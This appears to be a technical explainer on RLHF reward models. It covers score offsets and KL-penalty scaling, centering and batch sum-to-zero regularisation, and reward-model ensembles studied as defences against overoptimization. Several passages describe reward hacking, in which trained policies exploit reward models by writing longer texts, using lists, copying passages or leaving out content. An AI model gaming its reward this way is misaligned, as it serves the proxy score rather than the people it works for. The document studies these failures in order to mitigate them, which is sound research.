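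PPO's value function has to learn any constant offset in the reward scores. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 104 and 106, but the value function predicts 0. PPO then raises the probability of both because they score far above the prediction, although only the two-point difference is informative. Over many samples the common part averages out, since a policy can't make every response more likely at once, but in a small batch it adds a lot of noise. Once the value function has learned to predict 105, the two responses get advantages of −1 and +1. A constant shared by all prompts is easy to learn, unlike one that differs from prompt to prompt.

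Starting the value function from the reward model's weights helps less with this than it might seem, because the reward model is trained only on its output at the final token. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model's output is −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the last. A value function with these initial weights would start several points below the score it should predict.

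The constant causes the most obvious problems when a developer mixes a fixed score with the reward model's scores. This is commonly done for responses that reach the length limit before they end. The reward model has never learned to score unfinished text, so Huang and colleagues give these responses a score of −1, a rule they think Stiennon and colleagues also used. If finished responses average +5, a cut-off response scores 6 points below the average. If they average −5, it scores 4 points above the average, and RL trains the policy to ramble until it hits the limit. The reward models in these two cases could have the same accuracy and log loss.

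The seeds in the table show that this could easily happen. A 2.8-billion-parameter model one standard deviation below the average would have a mean score of about −1.5, so a score of −1 would slightly reward not finishing. At one standard deviation above, the mean would be 3.3 and the same score would be a penalty of 4.3 points. Even with a sensible zero point, −1 may not penalize truncation on every prompt. In two of the paper's printed examples, finished summaries from a supervised policy score −3.4 and −4.0, so a truncated one would have scored higher. The trained policies did learn to end their summaries, but it is safer to base the score for unfinished responses on measured scores, for instance by setting it below the lowest 1% of the starting policy's finished responses.

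### Scale and the KL penalty

Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving beta, so anything that widens the reward gaps, such as a margin or an extra epoch, weakens the KL penalty even if beta stays the same. Huang and colleagues used a beta of 0.05 for every model size. The scores of their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model were spread 1.4 times as widely as those of the 2.8-billion one, so a beta of 0.05 with the larger model was roughly equivalent to 0.036 with the smaller one. This is only approximate because the spread also includes differences between prompts, which don't affect the ideal policy.

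GRPO in its original form subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale. For the scores 4, 5, 6 and 9, the standard deviation is 1.87 and the results are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Doubling the scores also doubles the standard deviation, so the results stay the same. The KL penalty is a separate term in GRPO's loss, and its weight relative to the normalised scores does not depend on the reward model's scale.

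The drawback of this normalisation is that it gives each prompt its own effective beta. Dividing a prompt's scores by their standard deviation is equivalent to keeping the scores and multiplying beta by that standard deviation. If a group's scores run only from 5.00 to 5.02, the division makes those differences as important as the differences in a group that runs from 2 to 8. For a learned reward model, differences that small are probably noise. Some recipes use little or no KL penalty, so the change in effective beta has little or no effect. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used open-source library for training language models, gives a GRPO configuration with 16 responses per prompt and a beta of 0.001. For GSPO, a variant of GRPO, it sets beta to zero.

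PPO usually includes the KL penalty in the reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes this reward as the reward model's score minus beta times the log ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's. PPO implementations often normalise the advantages, which measure how much better than expected each token turned out. This scales the score and the KL penalty together, so it doesn't change the balance between them. To make beta comparable across reward models, a trainer has to rescale the scores before subtracting the penalty.

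### The centering term

The most direct way to fix C(x) is to add a term to the reward model's loss. Eisenstein and colleagues use

loss = −log sigmoid(chosen score − rejected score) + η · (chosen score + rejected score)²,

where η is a small positive number. Their paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would push the sum away from zero. Since the text describes the term as pulling the sum towards zero, the plus sign belongs in a loss that training minimises, as above. Hugging Face includes the term in TRL as an option. Its documentation from April 2025 leaves the option off by default and sets η to 0.01 in its example.

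Suppose the chosen response scores 8 and the rejected one 6. With η at 0.01, the centering term adds 0.01 × (8 + 6)² = 1.96 to the loss, and its gradient lowers each score with a magnitude of 0.28. The Bradley-Terry gradient, which raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, has a magnitude of only 0.12, so at first training mostly lowers both scores together. By the time the scores are 1.2 and −0.8, the centering gradient has fallen to 0.008. This gradient is always the same for both scores, so it doesn't change the gap between them. Two scores can sum to zero with any gap, so for isolated pairs the term fixes the additive constant without changing the preferences the model can express.

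With rankings of more than two responses, the term also narrows the gaps between scores, because three responses can't all have different scores if every pair must sum to zero. For K responses whose scores average zero, the term summed over all pairs is η(K − 2) times the sum of the squared scores. This is zero for K = 2, but for larger K it penalizes widely spread scores. The penalty is weak at a coefficient of 0.01, and it may even help, since the plain loss tends to make the gaps too wide.

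A centered score of zero marks the midpoint between the two responses in a training pair, or the model's prediction of that midpoint, so it can represent different quality for different prompts. If both responses to one prompt were excellent and both responses to another were poor, the centering term pulls both midpoints to zero. Centered scores are therefore comparable only relative to the responses in the training data, which is enough to combine models trained on the same data but not to compare quality across prompts.

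*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) also adds a prompt-specific constant to the reward so that each prompt's average reward is close to zero. According to the paper, this helps stabilise training across prompts.

### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, propose a similar-looking term for a different purpose, to help the reward model still rank well on unfamiliar text. Their "over-optimization" is mostly overfitting of the reward model, which they measure on new prompts and new kinds of responses.

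Their explanation starts from the scoring layer, which multiplies the final hidden state, a long vector h, by a vector of weights W. The reward gap for a pair is

gap = ‖W‖ · ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖ · cosine of the angle between W and the difference.

Here ‖·‖ is the norm, or length, of a vector. The norm of the weights starts at about 1 and was still close to 1 after training with several base models and seeds. The model therefore has to widen the gap by turning the hidden states towards W or moving them further apart. Hong and colleagues found that the distance between the two hidden states grew during training and that a growing minority of pairs ended up very far apart. They argue that this dispersion is the main source of the overfitting, by analogy with classifiers that become overconfident as their outputs grow.

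*When Distance Distracts* (2025) examines how the same distance between hidden states affects the gradient. The gradient for the weights W is proportional to this distance, so pairs with very different representations can dominate training over pairs with fine differences. The paper proposes NormBT, a normalised version of the Bradley-Terry loss, to improve learning from the fine-grained pairs.

Hong and colleagues' remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), averages all the scores in a batch, chosen and rejected, and adds the square of that average to the loss:

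loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (mean score of the batch)².

Eisenstein and colleagues square the sum of the two scores in each pair and then average over pairs, while BSR averages the scores over the batch and then squares the result. If a batch contains one pair with scores of 10 and 8 and another with −8 and −10, the batch mean is zero, so BSR adds no penalty, while the pairwise term adds a large one. BSR therefore fixes one overall zero point but leaves the constants for individual prompts free.

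The paper's argument for why BSR reduces dispersion relies on an incorrect gradient. In the paper, the gradient for each response is proportional to that response's own score, which would pull in outliers. Differentiating the printed loss instead gives a gradient proportional to the batch mean, which is the same for every response. If a batch has two responses with scores of 50 and −50, the mean is zero, so the gradient is zero for both. By this formula, BSR can't target extreme scores or directly narrow a gap. Yet the hidden-state norms of the trained models varied much less with BSR. The effect could be indirect, since the scores share nearly all their weights and holding their mean at zero restricts how the hidden states can move. The code may also differ from the printed formula.

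#### Tests on unseen data

Hong and colleagues trained reward models on six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen families. The training set had 51,200 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from 17 language models. The gold preferences came from ArmoRM, an existing reward model. They built four test sets, one for each combination of familiar or new prompts with responses from the same 17 models or from four new ones.

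Responses from new models reduce a reward model's agreement with the gold ranking much more than new prompts do. Kendall's tau measures this agreement and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For a plain reward model, tau was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. RL causes the same kind of shift, because it changes the model that writes the responses.

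BSR agreed best with the gold model on all four test sets, and within each model family its lead over the plain loss grew with model size. Hong and colleagues compared it with three other losses:

- A hinge loss, which stops pushing once the gap reaches a set size, sometimes beat the plain loss on responses from new models.
- A normalised loss divides the gap by the combined size of the two scores, √(chosen² + rejected²). It did worse than the plain loss on every test set. The divided gap can't exceed √2, so the model can never predict a preference with more than 80% confidence.
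- A loss with extra terms that push the chosen score above zero and the rejected score below zero was consistently less accurate than the plain loss.

For any given gap, the extra terms in the last loss are smallest when the two scores are equally far from zero, so they center each pair much as the pairwise term does, but they also push the scores further apart. Since this loss did worse, a fixed zero point alone doesn't make a reward model more robust, and BSR's benefit more likely comes from the smaller dispersion. The experiment doesn't include Eisenstein and colleagues' term, which would have separated the effect of centering from that of widening the gap.

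In a larger test, Hong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with BSR on Skywork's 80,000 pairs and used Skywork's published reward model as the plain baseline. The table gives percent accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
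| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Overall accuracy didn't change, but BSR raised accuracy on hard pairs by up to 7.9 points and lowered it on easy pairs by up to 6.5. In RM-Bench, a pair is hard when the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted, and easy when the better one is. BSR therefore seems to weaken the reward model's preference for length and formatting while leaving its ability to judge content about the same. This can still be useful, because the RM-Bench paper, which Hong and colleagues cite, found that accuracy on hard pairs is the best predictor of the trained policy's quality and that accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it.

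They also compared the effective rank of the hidden states, which measures roughly how many independent directions the vectors use. It was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench for the plain model, and 33.5 and 33.6 for the model trained with BSR. They interpreted the plain model's increase as a sign that it had compressed the training data in a way that didn't carry over to new text. Because Skywork trained the baseline, training differences besides BSR could contribute to this result and to those in the table.

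#### Results after RL

In the first RL experiment, Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one plain and one with BSR. With the plain model, the gold score stopped rising in the second half of training, although the reward model's score kept rising. With BSR, the gold score rose throughout.

The BSR experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts from each response's score the mean score of the other responses to the same prompt. A constant added to every score cancels in this subtraction, so the improvement can't come directly from a better zero point. It must come from a better ranking or from different gaps between scores. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so if BSR narrowed the gaps, part of its advantage could come from the same effect as raising beta.

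In the second experiment, they used the two 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a policy of the same size, then measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| RL with the plain reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| RL with BSR (λ = 0.001) | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The paper reports a 7% relative gain in win rate, which is a rise of 0.6 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 9% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the gain could be due to chance. The drop in length of almost 40% is much too large to be chance. It fits the RM-Bench results, since a policy is less likely to learn to write long, elaborate answers when the reward model favours them less.

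### Shifting and rescaling after training

A developer can also keep the loss unchanged and adjust the model after training. Huang and colleagues followed Stiennon and colleagues and shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries average zero. They scored every reference summary in the supervised dataset, computed the mean, and subtracted it from the bias of the scoring layer. After the shift, a positive score means better than the average reference summary, and a fixed penalty of −1 has a similar meaning for every seed. The shift requires one pass over the references and can't change the ranking. It also doesn't change the scale or the constants for individual prompts.

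For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues whitened the scores, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, to make training more stable and to balance the score against the KL penalty. With a standard deviation of one, a given beta has a similar effect across reward models. Whitening uses statistics across prompts, whereas GRPO normalizes within each prompt, so differences between the prompts' constants remain after whitening and inflate the standard deviation.

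Huang and colleagues tested another form of whitening in PPO. After the KL penalty is added to each token's reward, it rescales the rewards around their mean without moving the mean. Policies trained with this whitening wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons against the reference summaries than policies trained without it. Among summaries of similar length, the two groups did about equally well, so most of the drop in win rate seems to come from length.

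The formula suggests why, if PPO ignores the positions after the end of a summary. In a batch of 30-token summaries that all score 3, leaving aside the small KL penalties, the reward is 3 at the last token and 0 at the other 29, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Whitening turns each 0 into (0 − 0.1)/0.54 + 0.1, or about −0.09, so each extra token now lowers the total reward. If the summaries scored −3 instead, each extra token would raise it by about 0.09. The zero point of the reward model would then determine whether whitening favours short or long responses.

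To set both the zero point and the scale, a trainer can score several responses from the starting policy to each of a few hundred prompts. Subtracting the overall mean sets the zero point, and dividing by the average standard deviation within a prompt sets the scale of the rewards relative to the KL penalty, which is weighted by beta. Using the same mean and standard deviation for the whole RL run keeps the reward function from changing during training. This adjustment also makes comparing two reward models at the same beta much fairer. It is unnecessary with GRPO if there are no fixed penalties.

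### The other meaning of reward centering

In general RL research, "reward centering" refers to a different method. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studies continuing tasks, in which an agent acts forever and collects a reward at every step. While the policy learns, the method subtracts a running average of the rewards from each new reward. This is separate from how a reward model is trained.

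Centering solves a problem caused by discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1. If the average reward per step is r, the value of every state contains the same large term r/(1 − γ). In one example, an agent cycles through three states and earns 3 points per cycle, or 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the states' values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centering they are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, and the value function can be fitted to the differences between them. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the uncentered values by c/(1 − γ), or 100c here, and leaves the centered ones unchanged. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested the method on simulated robots and found average improvements of 8.5% to 158%, depending on the algorithm.

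Little of this carries over to RLHF, where a response ends and usually gets one score. Huang and colleagues set γ to 1, so adding c to the score changes the values by only c. Subtracting an average at every token could do harm. In a continuing task, the subtraction affects all policies equally because they take the same number of steps, but a language model can end its response at any token, so subtracting a positive constant per token would train it to stop sooner.

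## Building an ensemble and combining its scores

Two reward models can rank held-out pairs equally well and still differ on responses unlike those in the training data. This problem is called underspecification. Many reward models fit the same comparisons, and the comparisons don't determine which model is right on other kinds of responses. In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models diverge when only their random seeds differ. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same data, which produced 25 reward models per size for each task.

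Reward models of the same size had similar accuracy on held-out pairs of Reddit summaries. The smallest averaged 65.8% (standard deviation 0.3 points) and the largest 71.4% (0.8 points). Their differences appeared when Eisenstein and colleagues used each 3-billion-parameter model to pick the best of 64 summaries and scored its choices with the others. The picking model's own average score rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for its choice. That gain was 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, but only 76% as large when scored by models with a different one. Two models picked the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and only 26% of the time if they didn't. RL increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

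An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and uses a fixed rule to combine their scores into the one number that the policy trains on. If only one model overrates a response, the others' scores can hold the reward down, but the ensemble is no better than a single model if they all overrate it.

### Choosing how the members differ

Repeating reward training with new seeds is the least compute-intensive way to get different ensemble members. Each new seed changes the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the data, but all the members start from the same pretrained weights, so they represent text in similar ways.

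Members can also train on different samples of the comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried this with small versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher. For each member, they gave every pair a weight of 2 or 0 at random, so each member trained on about half the data. They then tested whether the ensemble's error on each pair correlated with the variance among its members' predictions. To measure the error, they took the true probabilities from a reward model trained on all the human comparisons. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and reached only 0.36 with 42. Training on random halves raised it slightly, but not significantly.

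Gleave and Irving also used the spread to choose which pairs people should label. Picking the 4,096 pairs with the most disagreement produced no better reward model than picking pairs at random. They suspected that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too similar. Their result is evidence against using the spread as a warning signal, but averaging the members' scores can still cancel errors without identifying them. They didn't train a policy, so they didn't test the ensemble on the unusual text that RL produces.

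Changing the pretraining seed gives more varied ensemble members. In the T5 experiment, it also changed the pretraining data, because no run covered the whole corpus and each used a different sample of it. But few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained models, but the largest has only 3 billion parameters. Mixing reward models built on different base models, such as Llama and Qwen, avoids the extra pretraining.

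### Combining the scores

Suppose three members give response A the scores 1.0, 1.2 and −2.0, and response B the scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6.

| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.07 | 0.50 | B |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |
| Minimum | −2.00 | 0.40 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −1.40 | 0.42 | B |

The right choice depends on why the third member scored A so low. If it detected a real fault, the median discards the one useful score, but if it made a mistake, the other rules reject the better response. The argument for caution is that overrating a response does more harm in RL than underrating one. The policy writes an overrated response more and more often, so the damage grows, while an underrated response becomes rarer and the policy can usually find another good one.

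The example assumes that all three members use the same zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't guarantee. Adding 3 to the second member's scores and subtracting 3 from the third's changes no member's ranking, but A's scores become 1.0, 4.2 and −5.0, and B's become 0.5, 3.4 and −2.4. The minimum is now the third member's score both times, and the median is the first member's. Unless the members disagree by several points, each rule always returns the same member's score, and the other two have no effect.

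Which model that is depends on chance. If the second member gets the −3 and the third gets the +3, the minimum is −1.8 for A and −2.6 for B, so A now ranks higher. The mean doesn't change because the offsets cancel. A penalty on the spread has the same problem as the minimum, since most of the spread comes from the offsets. Eisenstein and colleagues added their centering term to the loss for this reason.

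Differences in scale also affect the mean. If the third member's scores had a fifth of the spread, at −0.4 for A and 0.12 for B, the mean would be 0.60 for A and 0.34 for B, and the preference would flip. A member whose reward gaps have grown too large from overlong training therefore gets extra weight in the average. Before combining members, a trainer should shift and rescale each member's scores using the same set of responses.

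Using the minimum score leaves no coefficient to tune, but adding members makes the rule stricter as well as more reliable. If the members' scores for a response are normally distributed, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16 and the lowest of ten 1.54. Other methods subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from the mean, which lets the trainer set the strictness directly. A coefficient for the standard deviation is easier to carry over from one set of reward models to another, because doubling all the scores doubles both the standard deviation and the mean but quadruples the variance.

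### Ensembles in the gold-model experiment

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used open models to repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In a second version of the data, they flipped a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five proxies of the same size, either 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The proxies in an ensemble trained on the same data for five epochs and differed only in their seeds.

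"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tests three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It optimizes a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against each ensemble, using best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples and PPO for 3,000 steps.

In best-of-n selection with the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score still fell at high n under the mean, but not under the other two rules. The percentage improvements are hard to interpret because the gold score's zero point is arbitrary. Coste and colleagues also compared the chosen responses prompt by prompt. The noisy-label ensembles' responses had higher gold scores than the single models' on about 58% of prompts,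 and the three rules differed by only half a percentage point. With the largest proxies, the figure was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

The choice of rule mattered more under PPO. With noisy labels, policies trained on the mean beat the single-model policies on 51% of prompts with the smallest proxies and 56% with the largest. The variance penalty raised these figures to 59% and 63%. The penalty seems to have helped by discouraging the policy from moving towards responses that earned high mean rewards even though the members disagreed on them. During training, the variance among the members grew about 2.5 times with the mean as the reward, but only by about 20% with the penalty.

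In PPO, taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalizing their variance fully stopped overoptimization only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (beta = 0.01). The gold score then no longer fell, even when they extended the run to 10,000 steps, and the KL penalty did not notably reduce performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a beta of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

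PPO probably needs a KL penalty because it can move further from the initial policy than best-of-n can. Best-of-n with 12,500 samples moves the distribution by at most 8.4 nats, while PPO can go far enough to reach text that all five members overrate. For such text, even the lowest score is high and the variance can be small, so neither rule reduces the reward. The KL penalty still works in this case because it doesn't depend on the members' scores.

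Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of four clearly outperformed ensembles of three, but a fifth member usually added little. Their ensemble members shared a pretrained model, so the result may not hold for more varied ones. They also collected all comparisons before RL began, so they didn't test how much an ensemble helps when the trainer keeps updating the reward models with new data.

The experiment's design probably makes ensembles look better than they are. Random label flips don't reproduce the biases that human annotators share, which every member would learn, and the experiment counts any biases of the gold model as correct. The remaining errors come mostly from limited data, random noise and small proxy models, and these are more likely to vary from seed to seed. Training for five epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5 may also have led the single models to memorize some of the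 flipped labels, giving the ensemble more errors to correct.

### Results with human comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues trained T5 reward models on human preferences for summaries and helpful dialogue, and combined them into ensembles of five. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model, trained on the same preferences, judged the results. Reward models with 3 billion parameters chose the best of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses, and the table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy. Responses chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue.

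| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Dialogue, fine-tuning seeds | Dialogue, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |

Every ensemble beat the single model, and for every rule the pretraining-seed ensemble beat the fine-tuning-seed one. The plain mean scored best in all four columns, which seems to contradict the advantage of cautious rules in the gold-model experiment. The difference may depend on how erratic the members are. With the smallest T5 models, the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean on summaries, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance was a bigger problem there. Coste and colleagues' proxies, some of them very small and trained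 on noisy labels, were probably even more erratic. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also argues against treating the mean as the one correct rule, because each rule trades off bias and variance differently.

In RL, the ensembles allowed a weaker KL penalty, within limits. The next table shows the judge's average score for dialogue policies trained with PPO against the smallest reward models, with ensemble scores combined by averaging.

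| Beta | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

When beta fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the single model did worse while the pretraining-seed ensemble still improved. At 0.025 all three had declined, though the pretraining-seed ensemble lost much less than the others. With larger reward models, this ensemble's score did not fall at any point in the tested range. But the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it may have shared their errors. Judging the policies with a prompted PaLM 2 model instead revealed more overoptimization.

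The same results include a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, which is smaller than five 770-million-parameter models together (3.85 billion). In best-of-64 selection on summaries, the single large model won 85.3% of the time, about the same as the pretraining-seed ensemble of smaller models (85.0%) and well ahead of the fine-tuning-seed ensemble (81.4%). In PPO on summaries with beta at 0.01, the pretraining-seed ensemble did best, with a judge's score of 2.04, compared with 1.73 for the single large model and 1.56 for the fine-tuning-seed ensemble. If a larger base model is available, it therefore seems a better use of memory than several small members that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds.

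### Why shared errors survive

Some faults appeared in every ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found five by comparing trained policies with the preference data:

- In dialogue, the share of responses written as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in both the preferred and the rejected responses of the training data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied much longer passages from the original post.
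- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter.
- Those summaries also left out more of the numbers, which made them less specific.

On the factual task, ensembles did little better than single models, and varying the pretraining seed added almost no benefit over varying only the fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues think all the reward models led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing very little.

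A short calculation shows the limit of averaging. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in the mean of k members is then

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If the members' errors are independent, averaging five members cuts the error variance to 20% of a single member's. With a correlation of 0.5, three members cut it to 67%, four to 62.5% and five to 60%, and no number of members can bring it below 50%. The spread between members doesn't measure the error they share, because the expected variance between them is σ² · (1 − ρ), where σ² is the error variance of a single member and ρ is the correlation between members' errors. If the errors are identical, the spread is zero however large they are.

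RL makes shared errors larger because it trains the policy toward responses that the ensemble overrates. Suppose five members have learned to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every 100 extra characters, though length adds nothing to quality. Between two summaries that differ by 20 characters, this error is at most 0.24 points and rarely changes the ranking. If the policy learns to write 500 characters more, the errors grow to between 4 and 6 points. Using the mean score leaves an error of 5.0 points, using the minimum leaves 4.0, and subtracting one standard deviation from the mean leaves 4.3. Removing the reward for length would take a penalty of about seven standard deviations, which would also suppress many good responses.

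Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Disagreement within an ensemble tends to reflect uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses, but understates it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This is compatible with the growing disagreement during RL. Once nearly every response is a list, the members' shared preference for lists no longer helps to rank the responses, and the ranking depends on smaller features on which the members differ.

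Mixing model families may reduce the correlation, but doesn't guarantee it. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models from five families, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs in which one response tries to exploit the reward model. The models' average accuracy in preferring the honest response ranged from 68% to 84%, but each had at least one weak category. On an attack called hedge stripping, which judging by its name removes expressions of doubt, one GRM model was correct only 21% of the time and a model from the FsfairX family 40%. Both did worse than guessing, so averaging their scores would probably not fix the problem. The two models belong to different families, but their names show that both build on Llama 3 models. *HARVE* tested each model separately, so it doesn't show how a mixed ensemble would perform. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* makes the general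 point that using different seeds or models doesn't ensure different errors on the responses that optimization reaches.

Before RL, a trainer can roughly estimate the overlap between candidate members by having each one pick the best of 64 responses and scoring the picks with the others. If the picks' gain over random responses is nearly as large under the other members' scores, the ensemble will add little. Low agreement is harder to interpret, because the members' scores may differ on details but all still favor longer responses. The trainer should therefore also compare the length and format of the picks with those of random responses.

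### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble needs a separate network for each member. For five 7-billion-parameter reward models, the weights alone take about 70 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and scoring each response requires five forward passes. Memory is often the bigger obstacle, because the passes can run in parallel on separate hardware and scoring a finished response is usually much faster than generating it token by token. The table compares ensembles that need less memory or compute, with approximate figures for the same model size.

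| Form | Memory for weights | Passes per response | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full models | 70 GB | 5 | Cost |
| Five LoRA adapters on one model | just over 14 GB | 5 | Members share the original weights |
| One model with five scoring layers | 14 GB | 1 | Members share all features |
| One model with averaged weights | 14 GB | 1 | No spread between members |

#### LoRA members

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to a fixed weight matrix, so each ensemble member needs little extra memory. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five such members on Llama 2 7B. Together, the members' trainable weights equaled only 1.25% of the model's parameters. But ordinary LoRA members were too similar. The spread of their scores rose quickly early in RL and then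 did little to separate good responses from those of an overoptimized policy.

To make the ensemble members differ, Zhai and colleagues stack one of the two matrices from every member and add a training term that favors a high ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If two members each have a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are at right angles. With this term, the spread grew gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. But the term only measures differences between weights, and members with different weights can still make the same error.

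On dialogue comparisons, a single fully fine-tuned model was 68.5% accurate, the ordinary LoRA ensemble 71.0% and the diverse one 72.0%. The comparison doesn't include a single LoRA model, so some of the gain may come from LoRA itself, which may overfit less than full fine-tuning. In RL on summaries, using the diverse ensemble's mean score as the reward still led to strong overoptimization. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean removed it, which agrees with the PPO results of Coste and colleagues. According to Zhai and colleagues, this penalty can also keep the policy away from good responses that merely look unfamiliar, and computing the nuclear norm slows training.

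Another weakness is that the training loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the average of the five scores, so no single member has to fit the labels. One member's score could rise and another's fall by the same amount without changing the loss. Part of the spread in the members' scores could therefore be arbitrary, though this may matter little if all members start from the same model. Training each member on its own loss, with a centering term, would avoid the problem.

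#### Several scoring layers on one model

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble whose members share everything except the final layer. One 1.3-billion-parameter model computes the hidden state, three scoring layers turn it into three scores, and the policy receives the lowest. In a gold-model experiment with 25% label noise, this ensemble reached about the same gold score as three separate models, and both avoided the decline that PPO showed with a single reward model. The shared model needed one epoch of reward training to prevent overoptimization, and the separate models needed three.

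Taking the minimum matters here because each score is the product of a weight vector and the same hidden state. The mean of the three scores equals the score from one layer with the averaged weights, so using the mean would give the output of an ordinary reward model. The minimum can differ from the mean, but only where the three weight vectors give different scores. If the shared hidden state represents a bad response as a good one, all three scores will probably be too high.

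Ahmed and colleagues report large savings in memory and time without giving figures. They limited the ensemble to three members because they understood earlier work to show no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gain from a fourth. With separate scoring layers, an extra member adds only a few thousand weights, so memory is no reason to stop at three. However, Ahmed and colleagues' own tests suggested that more layers might add noise. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites another comparison that found LoRA members more effective against reward hacking than separate scoring layers, which is plausible because LoRA members can also differ in their hidden states.

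#### Averaging the weights

WARM, a method that Ramé and colleagues published in 2024, trains several reward models and averages their weights into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. When the members' weights differ only slightly, the network's score is close to the mean of their scores. If the averaged weights are w and member i's weights are w + dᵢ, then that member's score is, to a first approximation, r(w) plus the gradient of r at w times dᵢ. The dᵢ sum to zero, so the members' mean score is approximately r(w).

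Weight averaging works only if the members remain close enough in weight space. Two networks with different pretraining seeds may store the same feature in different neurons, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated features. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually avoid this problem. *Rewarded soups* (2023) found that such networks could be combined even after RL with different rewards, in experiments on language and image models. This supports the assumption behind WARM, but the networks tested were policies, not reward models.

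Weight averaging requires members with a shared starting point, which rules out pretraining-seed ensembles, the type that did best in the T5 experiments. It also discards the members' separate scores, so the trainer can't take their minimum or penalize disagreement during RL. A developer who wants the separate scores can keep the original members and use them to score a sample of the policy's responses every few hundred steps, which takes far less compute than scoring every response five times.

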